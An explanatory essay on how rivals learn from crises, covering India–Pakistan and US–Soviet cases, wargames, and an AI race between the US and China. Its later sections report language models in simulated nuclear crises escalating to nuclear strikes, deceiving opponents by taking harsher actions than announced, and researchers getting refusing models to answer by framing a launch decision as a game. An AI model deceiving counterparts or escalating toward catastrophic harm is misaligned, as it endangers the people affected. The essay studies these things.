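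Leng measured coercion using records of what each state did during a crisis. His wider collection of 45 crises, available to other researchers as *Behavioral Correlates of War, 1816-1979* (Leng 2006), illustrates the method. The records come from newspapers, mainly the *New York Times*, and from diplomatic histories and chronologies. One computer program counts the actions and places them on a scale. Another searches for demands, notes any inducements that came with them, and classifies the response.

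In the 1983 study, Leng found a significant shift towards more coercive bargaining after unsuccessful crises. But the sample was small. It covered six pairs of rivals with three crises each, so each side had two chances to change strategy. That gives at most 24 observations, and they are not independent because rivals react to each other.

Some of the shift could also have happened by chance. Suppose a state chooses a mild or a tough strategy by tossing a coin before each crisis, and mild strategies fail 70 percent of the time and tough ones 30 percent. After a failure, the state will be tougher in the next crisis 35 percent of the time and milder only 15 percent, although it has learned nothing. After a success, these figures are reversed. So the states that succeeded provide a better test. Chance would make them milder on average, whereas Leng expected them to repeat the strategy that had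 worked.

Leng then asked what would happen if governments dropped these lessons. *Crisis Learning Games* analyses four games in which two players move in turn, know each other's preferences and look several moves ahead. The games favour cooperating first and then answering the other side in kind. But *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining* (Leng, 1993) found that in real crises, answering in kind was more successful when a state showed its resolve before offering to cooperate. Stating intentions openly also helped. The results probably differ because players in the games already know what the other wants, so neither mistakes an early concession for weakness.

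### Three rivalries, seven wars

In *Bargaining and Learning in Recurring Crises*, Leng (2000) studied three long rivalries: the United States and the Soviet Union, Egypt and Israel, and India and Pakistan. These rivalries produced twelve major crises and seven wars in the quarter-century after the Second World War. Leng found that leaders usually drew lessons that made the next dispute more hostile and more likely to end in war.

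In the spring of 1965, India and Pakistan fought over the Rann of Kutch, a salt marsh on their border. India responded cautiously because the terrain favoured Pakistan, but Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, attributed this caution to Hindu passivity. Britain mediated, and the dispute went to arbitration. A few months later Ayub sent disguised fighters into Indian-held Kashmir, expecting another limited fight and more outside mediation. But Indians had criticised their government for being too soft in the Rann. This time India sent regular troops into Pakistani-held Kashmir, and the two countries went to war.

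As Leng would expect, Pakistan repeated a strategy that had worked and India abandoned one that had not. The two crises were so close together that slower changes, such as economic growth or a new generation of leaders, cannot explain much of the difference.

The Rann also shows how mediation can backfire. Leng found that superpower mediation in the Middle East and South Asia encouraged rivals to take greater risks in later crises. A rival who expects outsiders to step in has less reason to back down. Nasser knew in 1967 that Israel was militarily stronger than Egypt, but he remembered that the superpowers had rescued him at Suez in 1956. He was therefore more willing to risk a war, which Egypt lost in six days. His successor, Anwar Sadat, attacked Israeli forces in 1973 partly to make the United States put pressure on Israel. This worked much better, and Egypt eventually recovered the Sinai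 by negotiation.

### Learning, or a dangerous pair?

Most statistical studies have treated successive crises between the same states as separate events. Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson (2008), in *Serial crisis behavior and escalating risks*, object that researchers would conventionally treat Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962 as unrelated. That assumption is hard to defend if earlier crises help predict later ones.

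But earlier outcomes can predict later ones without either rival having learned anything. In a dissertation on the statistics of such data, Cook distinguishes true dependence, in which one outcome affects a later one, from lasting differences between the units, which here are pairs of states. Some pairs may be more dangerous from the start.

An invented example shows how these differences can look like hardening. Half of all pairs are dangerous and half are milder. A dangerous pair's crises each have a 50 percent chance of becoming a war, a milder pair's each have a 10 percent chance, and these chances never change. After any crisis, a dangerous pair has an 80 percent chance of having another, and a milder pair has a 40 percent chance.

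| Crisis | Dangerous pairs among those still having crises | Average chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 30% |
| Second | 67% | 37% |
| Third | 80% | 42% |
| Fourth | 89% | 46% |

The average rises by half because the milder pairs of rivals drop out. Researchers need to compare each pair with its own past to find out whether crises themselves make rivals more dangerous. Leng's 1983 study does this with six pairs that each had three crises, so none dropped out along the way. But this design excludes any rivals who learned to avoid each other after one crisis.

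Some evidence suggests that how a confrontation ends affects whether the rivals clash again. In Latin America between 1816 and 1986, pairs of states were less likely to clash again if they had negotiated a compromise, and more likely to if they were arguing over territory. But rivals with an easier dispute may also find it easier to compromise, so the apparent effect of compromise could partly reflect what they were arguing over. *Learning and the Evolution of Enduring International Rivalries* (1999) also cautions that learning does not necessarily promote peace and that misperception does not necessarily prolong a conflict.

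### India and Pakistan from 2001 to 2025

Since Kargil, India and Pakistan have had several crises that began with an attack by militants. Each time, India blamed groups based in Pakistan and had to decide how far to go in response.

| Crisis | Trigger | India's deepest strike | Weapons used | Length of military phase | Who arranged the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | Attack on India's parliament, 9 dead | None acknowledged | Artillery and small arms along the Line of Control | About ten months | The United States and Britain, with Pakistani promises to stop infiltration |
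| 2008 | Attacks in Mumbai, 166 dead | None | None | No military phase | The United States and Britain urged restraint, and Pakistan arrested suspects |
| 2016 | Attack on an army base at Uri, 19 dead | Just across the Line of Control | Commandos with light weapons | One night | Nobody: India said it planned no more raids, and Pakistan denied that one had happened |
| 2019 | Suicide bombing at Pulwama, 40 dead | Balakot, in Pakistan beyond Kashmir | Aircraft and guided bombs | Two days | Pakistan freed a captured pilot, with foreign governments pressing both sides |
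| 2025 | Attack on tourists at Pahalgam, 26 dead | Bahawalpur, about 100 km inside Pakistan, and several air bases | Missiles, drones, aircraft and artillery | Four days | Disputed: Donald Trump claimed the credit, and India said the two armies had agreed it directly |

After Kargil, critics in India said the government had reacted too slowly. When gunmen attacked parliament in December 2001, the government ordered mobilisation within five days and sent 800,000 troops towards the border. The American invasion of Afghanistan that autumn gave India both a model and a justification. Pakistan mobilised too. Musharraf, now Pakistan's president, promised in January 2002 to crack down on militants, but in May gunmen attacked an army camp in Kashmir and killed soldiers' relatives. Prime Minister Vajpayee said India was ready for a "decisive battle", and Pakistan tested three missiles.

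The armies came close to the kind of accident that brinkmanship depends on. An Indian general, Kapil Vij, exceeded his orders by moving his tanks near the border, and India replaced him, partly because the Americans insisted. American and British diplomats shuttled between the two capitals. India began to withdraw its troops in October 2002, so the crisis ended in a stalemate, though Pakistan had made a promise.

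After the crisis ended without war, Indian officers concluded that their slow mobilisation had given Pakistan time to prepare and outsiders time to intervene. They began planning smaller attacks that they could launch within days. Pakistan responded by developing a short-range nuclear missile for use against an invading force, so both governments were preparing to act faster in the next crisis.

Relations between India and Pakistan improved for a while anyway. In January 2004 they agreed to begin a wide-ranging dialogue. According to Wojczewski (2014), it led to a considerable rapprochement, but continued conflict then disappointed the hopes it had raised. In November 2008 gunmen from a Pakistani group killed 166 people in Mumbai. India did not use force, although this was the deadliest attack in the table. This is a serious problem for the idea that hardening is automatic, because India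 had tried coercion in 2002, the attacks had continued, and India was less coercive the next time.

The pattern fits much better from 2016 on. That September, India sent commandos across the Line of Control and announced the raid. Pakistan denied it had happened, so it did not have to retaliate. In February 2019, Indian aircraft bombed what India called a militant camp near Balakot. The next day Pakistan launched its own air strikes, shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. It released him two days later, and both governments claimed success.

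In 2025 India began at the level of force it had reached in 2019. On 7 May it struck nine sites, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most important province. Pakistan said it shot down five Indian aircraft that night, and India later admitted losing some without saying how many. Both sides sent drones and missiles over the following days. On 10 May India hit air bases, one of them next to the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and Pakistan fired at Indian bases. A ceasefire began that afternoon.

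Neither side backed down before the fighting started, but both stopped well short of the nuclear war they most feared. Fear of that war may have made the smaller fights easier to start. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. If each government believes the other will do almost anything to avoid a nuclear war, each can expect to get away with limited force. After every crisis, the most recent strike looks survivable, and a weaker response next time could look like a retreat.

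The military phase became much shorter than in 2001–02, but not necessarily safer. If each day of the ten-month mobilisation carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a major war, the total risk was about 3 percent. A four-day crisis with a one-in-100 chance each day would carry a total risk of about 4 percent. Short crises also leave almost no time for the visits and summits that helped in 1999 and 2002.

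Both governments declared victory in May 2025. If Leng is right that governments repeat what they think has worked, neither has much reason to be milder next time. Two days after the ceasefire, Modi said India had only paused its operation and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". In November a car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi killed more than a dozen people. India called it terrorism but did not attack Pakistan in the weeks that followed.

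### Other explanations for the hardening

India's strikes after 2016 all took place under Modi, whose party had long called for a tougher policy. A different party led the government in 2008, so the change could have come mainly from an election rather than from the experience of earlier crises. Clary (2022), in *The Difficult Politics of Peace*, explains swings between war and conciliation by what he calls leader primacy, meaning whether the leader controls foreign policy. Leader primacy fits Kargil, where generals planned an operation that wrecked their prime minister's diplomacy. It explains India's behaviour less well, since Modi had firm control and used it to strike harder.

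New weapons also matter. Neither side had many armed drones in 2002, and accurate missiles let a government hit a building in another country without sending in an army. India may have wanted to strike earlier but lacked a way to do it that seemed safe enough.

Paul (2006), in *Why has the India-Pakistan Rivalry Been so Enduring?*, emphasises that India is much stronger overall, but Pakistan has been strong enough around Kashmir to keep challenging it. This imbalance helps explain why crises recurred. It does not explain why India took no military action in 2008 but fired missiles in 2025, because India was the stronger side both times.

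Ebert and Blarel give learning a larger role. They argue that Pakistan's military has refused to admit that its attempts to change the status quo since 1998 have failed. Its leaders benefit politically from confrontation, and nuclear weapons protect them from some of the consequences. This differs from Leng's mechanism because a government that denies it failed will repeat its strategy rather than look for a tougher one.

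The strongest evidence that India learned from earlier crises comes from cases where officials changed their plans and gave a reason, as they did after the slow mobilisation of 2001–02. The increasing depth of India's strikes is weaker evidence, because it consists of only three steps by one government, and elections, weapons and experience changed together.

### Washington and Moscow after Cuba

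The United States and the Soviet Union had confronted each other over Berlin and Cuba within a year, and after October 1962 they became more careful. During the crisis, letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive, so in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The United States and the Soviet Union used the hotline in 1967 to keep the war between Israel and its neighbours from drawing them in. In 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft harassing each other at sea.

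The United States and the Soviet Union still competed, mostly through other countries' wars. In October 1973, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev suggested that he might send troops to the Middle East without the United States, which then put its forces on worldwide alert. The Soviets did not respond with an alert of their own, and the crisis passed within days.

Moscow also drew a lesson about power from Cuba. It had faced a much larger American arsenal, and it spent the following years building missiles until it had roughly caught up. In one sense, this was what a defeated state should do according to Leng. But the Soviets did not become more reckless as they grew stronger, and they did not attempt a similar challenge again. A rival's arms build-up after a defeat may therefore be preparation for the next challenge or protection against having to retreat again.

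The caution probably had other causes besides experience. The Berlin Wall had stopped the flight from East Germany, and the 1971 agreement settled much of the remaining dispute over Berlin. Once both sides could retaliate after a first strike, war was also certain to be worse for the Americans than it would have been in 1962. These changes would have made even two new governments with no memory of the Cuban missile crisis more careful.

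The caution had lapsed by 1983, under leaders who had not managed the 1962 crisis. Ronald Reagan was building up American forces and had called the Soviet Union an evil empire. Soviet intelligence had spent two years looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Later that month a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

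In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviets put some of their aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Germany, noticed the unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response. He did not know how worried the Soviets might be. A secret review for the White House in 1990 concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations on a hair trigger. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders seriously expected an attack or their forces were only taking precautions.

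The hotline was little help because NATO did not know it was in a crisis. American leaders had learned from the Cuban missile crisis how to behave once both sides recognised the danger, but they were slower to see that a routine exercise might look like preparation for war. When reports of Soviet fear reached Reagan, he took them seriously, and in January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech.

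### When rivals become more careful

Rivals seem to become more careful when both leaders have seen how easily they could lose control, and when they can set aside the dispute that brought them into conflict. Both conditions held for the superpowers after 1962. Egypt and Israel fought four wars before their 1979 peace treaty and have not fought each other since. The treaty returned the Sinai, the territory Egypt wanted, so better crisis management can explain only part of the change.

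Hardening is more common where territory remains in dispute and each side believes that firmness worked, or that more of it would have. In South Asia, militants can also start a crisis when neither government wants one. But rivals can harden without militants, as India and China did when they went from a bloodless standoff to a deadly one. Outside mediation helps end a crisis, but it may make the next one more likely if a weaker state learns that it can get attention by creating danger.

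There are too few rivalries to tell which of these conditions matters most. If each of the five conditions (disputed territory, militants, a shared near miss, secure nuclear forces and reliable mediators) is either present or absent, they can combine in 32 ways, but the evidence here comes from only four rivalries. The superpowers differed from India and Pakistan on almost all five, so comparing the two pairs cannot show whether the hotline would have helped in Kashmir, or whether Washington and Moscow would have kept fighting if they had shared a disputed border. Studying more crises between the same rivals adds less than it seems to, because most of these conditions stay the same from one crisis to the next.

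## Crisis simulations with officials, students and language models

A crisis game can put many groups through the same crisis, whereas each real crisis happens only once. The players act as governments, read a scenario and decide what to do next. They argue about troops and messages, so a game resembles a cabinet meeting more than a paid chicken experiment does. Researchers now also give these roles to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

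### Berlin games that would not escalate

Thomas Schelling organised games about Berlin for American officials in 1961, during the real crisis. An organiser of such games in the early 1960s described them in an interview kept by WGBH. A red team played the Soviet side, a blue team played the Western side, and a control team supplied events. The scenario usually began with an uprising in East Germany. Soviet troops then moved to take over Berlin, where about 7,000 American soldiers and 5,000 or 6,000 British and French ones might need rescuing.

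The organiser had expected that pushing players to the brink of nuclear war would be easy. His first game focused on the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, because the designers thought the fighting would turn nuclear almost at once. After many games, hardly anything had happened at the headquarters. The control team also tried to provoke each side with false reports about the other, but this rarely worked.

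He described these as games of chicken because each team tried to leave the next dangerous move to the other. Players regarded any shooting between American and Soviet soldiers as war, so the red team preferred to use East German troops. He also learned that speed often mattered more than size. If a platoon could not arrive within 24 hours, the job needed a company, and if the company took more than 72 hours, the job needed an even larger force.

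In one game, American, British, French and German players tested an agreement that divided a crisis into stages and fixed the decisions for each in advance. After two and a half days, they all agreed that it had mainly led them to argue about which stage they had reached instead of what to do next. A commitment to act at a certain point is weaker than it looks if the people who made it can still dispute whether that point has come.

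The organiser thought senior American officials were too cautious to act recklessly even in a game, and assumed that Soviet leaders were equally cautious. But Americans usually played the Soviet side too, so these games could not show what would happen if a Soviet leader took a risk that no American player would have taken, as Khrushchev did in Cuba a year later.

Written records support his memory of the players' caution. Reid Pauly later studied 26 political-military games that Americans played between 1958 and 1972 and found that players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none.

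### Cyber weapons and an AI tool

In 2023 Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer published results from a game in which 580 players faced a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon that could disable its rival's nuclear command system, and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Teams that feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from teams that trusted their cyber weapon too much and planned more aggressive attacks on the rival's nuclear forces. In chicken, a side that believes it can disarm its rival is less afraid of a crash. Vulnerable teams also tended to give subordinates or machines more authority to launch, which could make an accident more likely.

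From August 2023 to November 2024, *AI GONE AWRY Game* (Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, 2024) put people from government, the military, industry and universities through a simulated crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The players had to decide how best to use a new AI tool. The game's three designers also worked on a 2024 study that compared national security experts with language models in a US–China crisis. According to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the people and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. Another 2024 study, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

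NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) describes a more direct comparison. A human team and an AI system each played the US National Security Council in the same crisis, while NSI staff played China and responded to each council separately. Both councils faced the same opponent, but their crises could differ after the first turn. Later differences between the councils' choices might therefore reflect China's latest move rather than a difference in how people and AI systems make decisions.

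### Twenty-one nuclear crises between language models

In his own experiment, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Their developers have since released newer models. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and a cautious president worried about looking weak, and the other had a larger army and an unpredictable premier.

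Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions. They saw each action's description but not its number.

| Part of the ladder | Actions | Values | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 8 | −95 to −5 | Complete surrender, a minor pullback, a symbolic gesture |
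| Return to the start | 1 | 0 | All forces go back to their pre-crisis positions |
| Pressure without nuclear weapons | 11 | 3 to 100 | Protests, sanctions, all-out conventional war |
| Nuclear threshold | 5 | 125 to 450 | Alerts, a test explosion, a limited strike |
| Nuclear campaign | 4 | 575 to 950 | Several tactical strikes, threats against cities |
| Strategic nuclear war | 1 | 1000 | An attack on the capital and other cities |

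After each turn, the side that chose the higher action usually gained territory, and gained more when the gap between the two actions was larger. A side that got far enough ahead won outright.

Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. This table leaves out wins against a copy of the same model.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it went to 450 or higher | Games in which it reached 1000 |
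|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

In a typical game without a deadline, GPT-5.2's highest action was 175 on the escalation scale, the forward deployment of tactical nuclear weapons, compared with 900 in games with a deadline. In one 20-turn game, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted it would stay below the nuclear threshold. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

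This change is unlikely to be pure chance. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would have come in the deadline games only 3 percent of the time. Weaker opponents cannot explain the whole change either, because GPT-5.2 lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude and won all three of their deadline games. But the deadline games also had different scenarios, including an imminent nuclear attack and a plot to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

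A deadline could still plausibly make a losing side bolder, because waiting means certain defeat. The students in Jena who were due to finish far behind their partners also preferred a costly gamble to accepting the gap.

The models also misled each other. At low stakes, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. Once it chose actions above 200, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents did not adjust even though they could see its record.

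### How much nuclear war was there?

The 95 percent figure in King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) made headlines but is easy to misread. Payne reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95 percent of games, and that tactical nuclear use also occurred in 95 percent. The second figure seems to count every game in which a model chose an action at 450 or higher, but two of the actions above 450 are threats against cities, so some of these games may have had no nuclear strike.

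Nuclear actions rarely made an opponent retreat. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them, and after 18 percent of those at 450 or higher.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes raised a nuclear-level action by one to three steps to represent accidents or unauthorised acts. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, questions this rule's design and Payne's interpretation of it. One problem is that these accidents could only escalate the conflict, but chance can also prevent escalation. In one account of submarine B-59, a man blocking a ladder helped to stop an order for a nuclear torpedo.

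### Why did no model make a concession?

In about 650 choices, no model ever took one of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. But the models chose to return all their forces to their pre-crisis positions 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time. China and India ended the Doklam standoff in a very similar way. Payne's conclusion that the models never chose accommodation or withdrawal is therefore too strong. They sometimes swerved, but they never gave up more than they had gained since the crisis began.

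The estimate of zero concessions is also less precise than it would be with 650 independent choices, because choices within a game depend on each other. If each game counts as one observation, finding no concessions in 21 games is compatible with a true rate of up to 13 percent of games having one.

The rules also discouraged concessions. A model that chose a low action usually lost territory if its rival chose a higher one. The instructions described retreat as ruinous. In one scenario they said backing down would make allies defect, and in another that hesitation meant "total annihilation". In the earlier example, where a crash scores −10, increasing the loss from swerving alone from 1 to 9 raises each side's chance of holding firm from 10 to 50 percent.

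The models also had no private channel, and their list of actions didn't include an exchange like Kennedy's promise to remove the missiles from Turkey. Every game produced a winner, although many real crises end in compromise or stalemate. We therefore can't compare how often these games ended peacefully with how often real crises do.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let them set their own goals and describe their own moves. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They avoided war again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed.

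League and Dawson suspect that the goals given to the models matter more than the models' own tendencies. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, instead blame training texts that cover coercion and deterrence much more than de-escalation. League and Dawson cannot tell which difference mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let the players write their own moves. They propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying the goals and the form of the moves separately.

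Payne's results show that a simulation's rules cannot fully explain how its players behave. In the scenario about allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear alerts, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities in a 16-turn game. Running one model many more times would measure its behaviour more precisely but would not show whether other models or people behave the same way.

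How researchers frame the question also affects whether models answer it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes an experiment on whether the language of the instructions changes nine models' choices about a nuclear launch. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch, so the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game, and all nine then took part. A model's choices in a game may therefore poorly predict the advice it would give an official who asked directly.

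The Berlin games do not show that people are more careful than machines, because Payne did not have people play his game, and the officials in the Berlin games were not competing for territory under his scoring rule. No one's life was at risk in either set of games, but the officials were still cautious, perhaps because they brought habits from their jobs and had colleagues watching. So the absence of real consequences does not by itself make players reckless, though it may have made other players bolder than they would be in office.

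### Games about an AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a game in which players represent the United States, China and technology companies competing to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of three people who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies usually sided with their own governments, and both blocs often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military action to stop the other from deploying its AI. Players also sometimes used force earlier in the game, mostly over Taiwan.

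Players did agree to slow down and work on safety, but they struggled to trust each other, and deception was common. Theft of AI systems or the methods behind them was among the most frequent events. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between competitors.

The three facilitators became much more worried about a war over AI as they ran more games. Their concern should carry some weight because they watched almost 200 hours of play. But their findings are recurring patterns they remember, and they give no count of how many games turned violent. They also helped create a game meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and its starting conditions already resembled a race. Players may attack in the final hour partly because the session is ending and they want to see what happens.

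Players' choices in such a game are also hard to interpret. Someone playing China's leader may do what they expect China would do, or what they think it should do. The facilitators noticed that even Americans found it hard to switch quickly between playing a president of one party and a president of the other, and playing a foreign leader is probably harder.

RAND's *Day After AGI* exercises simulate the first decisions in a crisis caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work. Rich Girven, who works on the exercises, counted 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a session. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the total number of simulations in the hundreds.

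In four runs of a simulation described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players advised the American president after a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. If they wrongly blamed China, the president might demand that Beijing stop an attack it did not control. Beijing would be unable to swerve, and Washington could mistake its denials for resolve.

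## How far the evidence applies to an AI race between the United States and China

A cyberattack like the one in RAND's exercise would give a president hours or days to respond, much as the missiles in Cuba did. Most of an AI race moves more slowly. Companies train new models and governments restrict chip sales, but on most days nobody has to choose between yielding and war. Past crises are therefore a better guide to sudden confrontations like the cyberattack than to the rest of the race.

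### A standoff and a race compared

| | Acute standoff | AI race | Closest past case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the rival see the dangerous act? | Usually, once it has begun | It can see data centres, but little of the progress inside them | The missile gap before 1961 |
| Is there a deadline? | Often days or weeks away | None that both sides recognise | Berlin, 1958–61 |
| Who decides? | Leaders, sometimes their commanders | Mostly companies, though governments can restrict them | Chiang Kai-shek on Quemoy |
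| Can the rival see a retreat? | Yes, when troops or missiles leave | Hardly, and the retreating side can quickly reverse it | Galwan, June 2020 |
| What is the crash? | War | War, loss of control of AI, or both | No close match |

Before 1961 Americans had no good way to count Soviet missiles, and progress in AI is even harder to measure from outside. Governments can track chips and data centres, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that new algorithms can matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

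Khrushchev could set a deadline over Berlin, extend it and finally drop it. A government that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI within a year faces a deadline that neither side can extend so easily. Until then, each new model is a small step, so the race is more like the Nottingham escalation game than one-shot chicken. In that game, players who had refused to back down three times usually refused again. However, they knew which stage was the last, which nobody in an AI race knows.

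Chiang made it harder for Eisenhower to give up Quemoy by putting more troops there. Like Chiang, AI companies have interests of their own. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist Sarah Kreps warns that a company's misstep could start an escalation that no government planned. Restraint is also harder for a group of companies than for one leader, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers while its competitors share the benefit of a safer race.

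Slowing down is hard to prove, because a company can announce that it has stopped training a model and then carry on with other computers. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher writing in the same collection, notes that even a complete map of the world's AI chips would not show how they were being used. He suggests that countries report how they use their computing power, so that only a small amount remains unexplained. Somebody would have to check those reports. India says Chinese troops attacked at Galwan after Indian soldiers stopped them building, while China says Indian soldiers had crossed over to check on a post. Inspecting an AI laboratory could cause similar suspicion, because whoever learns how far a rival has got may also learn how to catch up.

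The AI race differs most from chicken in its crash. In the AI race, the crash would be a loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's intentions and nobody can correct them or shut them down. One country could cause this while racing alone. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reports analysts' fear that the race could drive all of humanity "off a cliff".

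### Is the race chicken at all?

In chicken, a side that swerves escapes the crash. In an AI race, a country that slowed down would not escape if its rival carried on and lost control of an AI that harmed everyone. Some analysts therefore prefer other models. Kreps describes openness about AI as a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that reveals its progress may fall behind one that hides it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that brinkmanship suits a single moment of danger and that AI will bring many smaller ones.

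Suppose the side that wins the race gains 1, the side that falls behind loses 1, and both sides lose 10 if there is a disaster. If both slow down, or both race without a disaster, each gets 0.

| Average payoff to a side | 5% risk, whoever races | 20% risk, whoever races | 5% risk with one racer, 25% with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 0.45 | −1.2 | 0.45 |
| Both slow down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
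| It slows down alone | −1.45 | −2.8 | −1.45 |
| Both race | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 |
| Resulting game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

In a stag hunt, each side does best to slow down if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race if it doesn't. Reassurance and inspections are then more useful than threats.

The race is chicken only if competition adds a lot of danger. If the risk with one country racing is 5 percent, the risk with both racing would have to exceed 14.5 percent. It could, if Brundage is right that competitors cut corners on safety. Leaders may also disagree about these risks, so one government could be playing chicken while its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever the other does. Snyder and Diesing found the same mismatch in some of the crises they studied.

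### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the United States and China will restrain each other by threatening sabotage. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. A country that had it alone might dominate all the others, or might lose control of it. Its rivals could not accept either result, so they would disable the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or, if those failed, missiles. Knowing this, neither government would try to get far ahead.

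"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state tried to dominate AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They think it already describes the situation, and they want governments to make it more stable by communicating better and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

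The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side's ability to retaliate discouraged both from attacking first. Mazarr objects that MAIM instead relies on a standing threat to attack first. He also thinks the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against threatening to stop a rival permanently, but delaying it by a few months might take much less, since a small number of large sites hold much of the computing power.

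A government would also have to know when to attack. AI Frontiers warns that a government might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud computing service for a dash to superintelligence. Suppose one large Chinese or American project in 20 is such a dash, and intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of the dashes and 10 percent of the harmless projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real dashes, so a government that attacked every flagged project would usually hit a harmless one.

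### Testing Delaney's 25 percent

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into steps and puts a number on each. Delaney assumes for simplicity that the United States is ahead.

- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence. A lead could grow quickly once AI automates AI research, though China would still have nuclear weapons.
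- If China expects this, there is a 60 percent chance that it attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months. China would not trust an American promise to respect its sovereignty, but it might fear retaliation or expect to catch up.
- If China attacks, there is a 60 percent chance that Washington backs down rather than risk a world war. Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but Washington might think China was bluffing.

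Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent.

The last step is the easiest to compare with past crises. MAIM is a compellent threat, so the table below replaces Delaney's 60 percent first with the success rates from Sechser and Fuhrmann's data, then with Kroenig's rate for the side with the smaller nuclear arsenal, which here is China.

| Basis for the last step | Chance that Washington backs down | All three steps happen | China attacks and Washington holds firm |
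|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's judgement | 60% | 25% | 17% |
| Threats by states without nuclear weapons | 33% | 14% | 28% |
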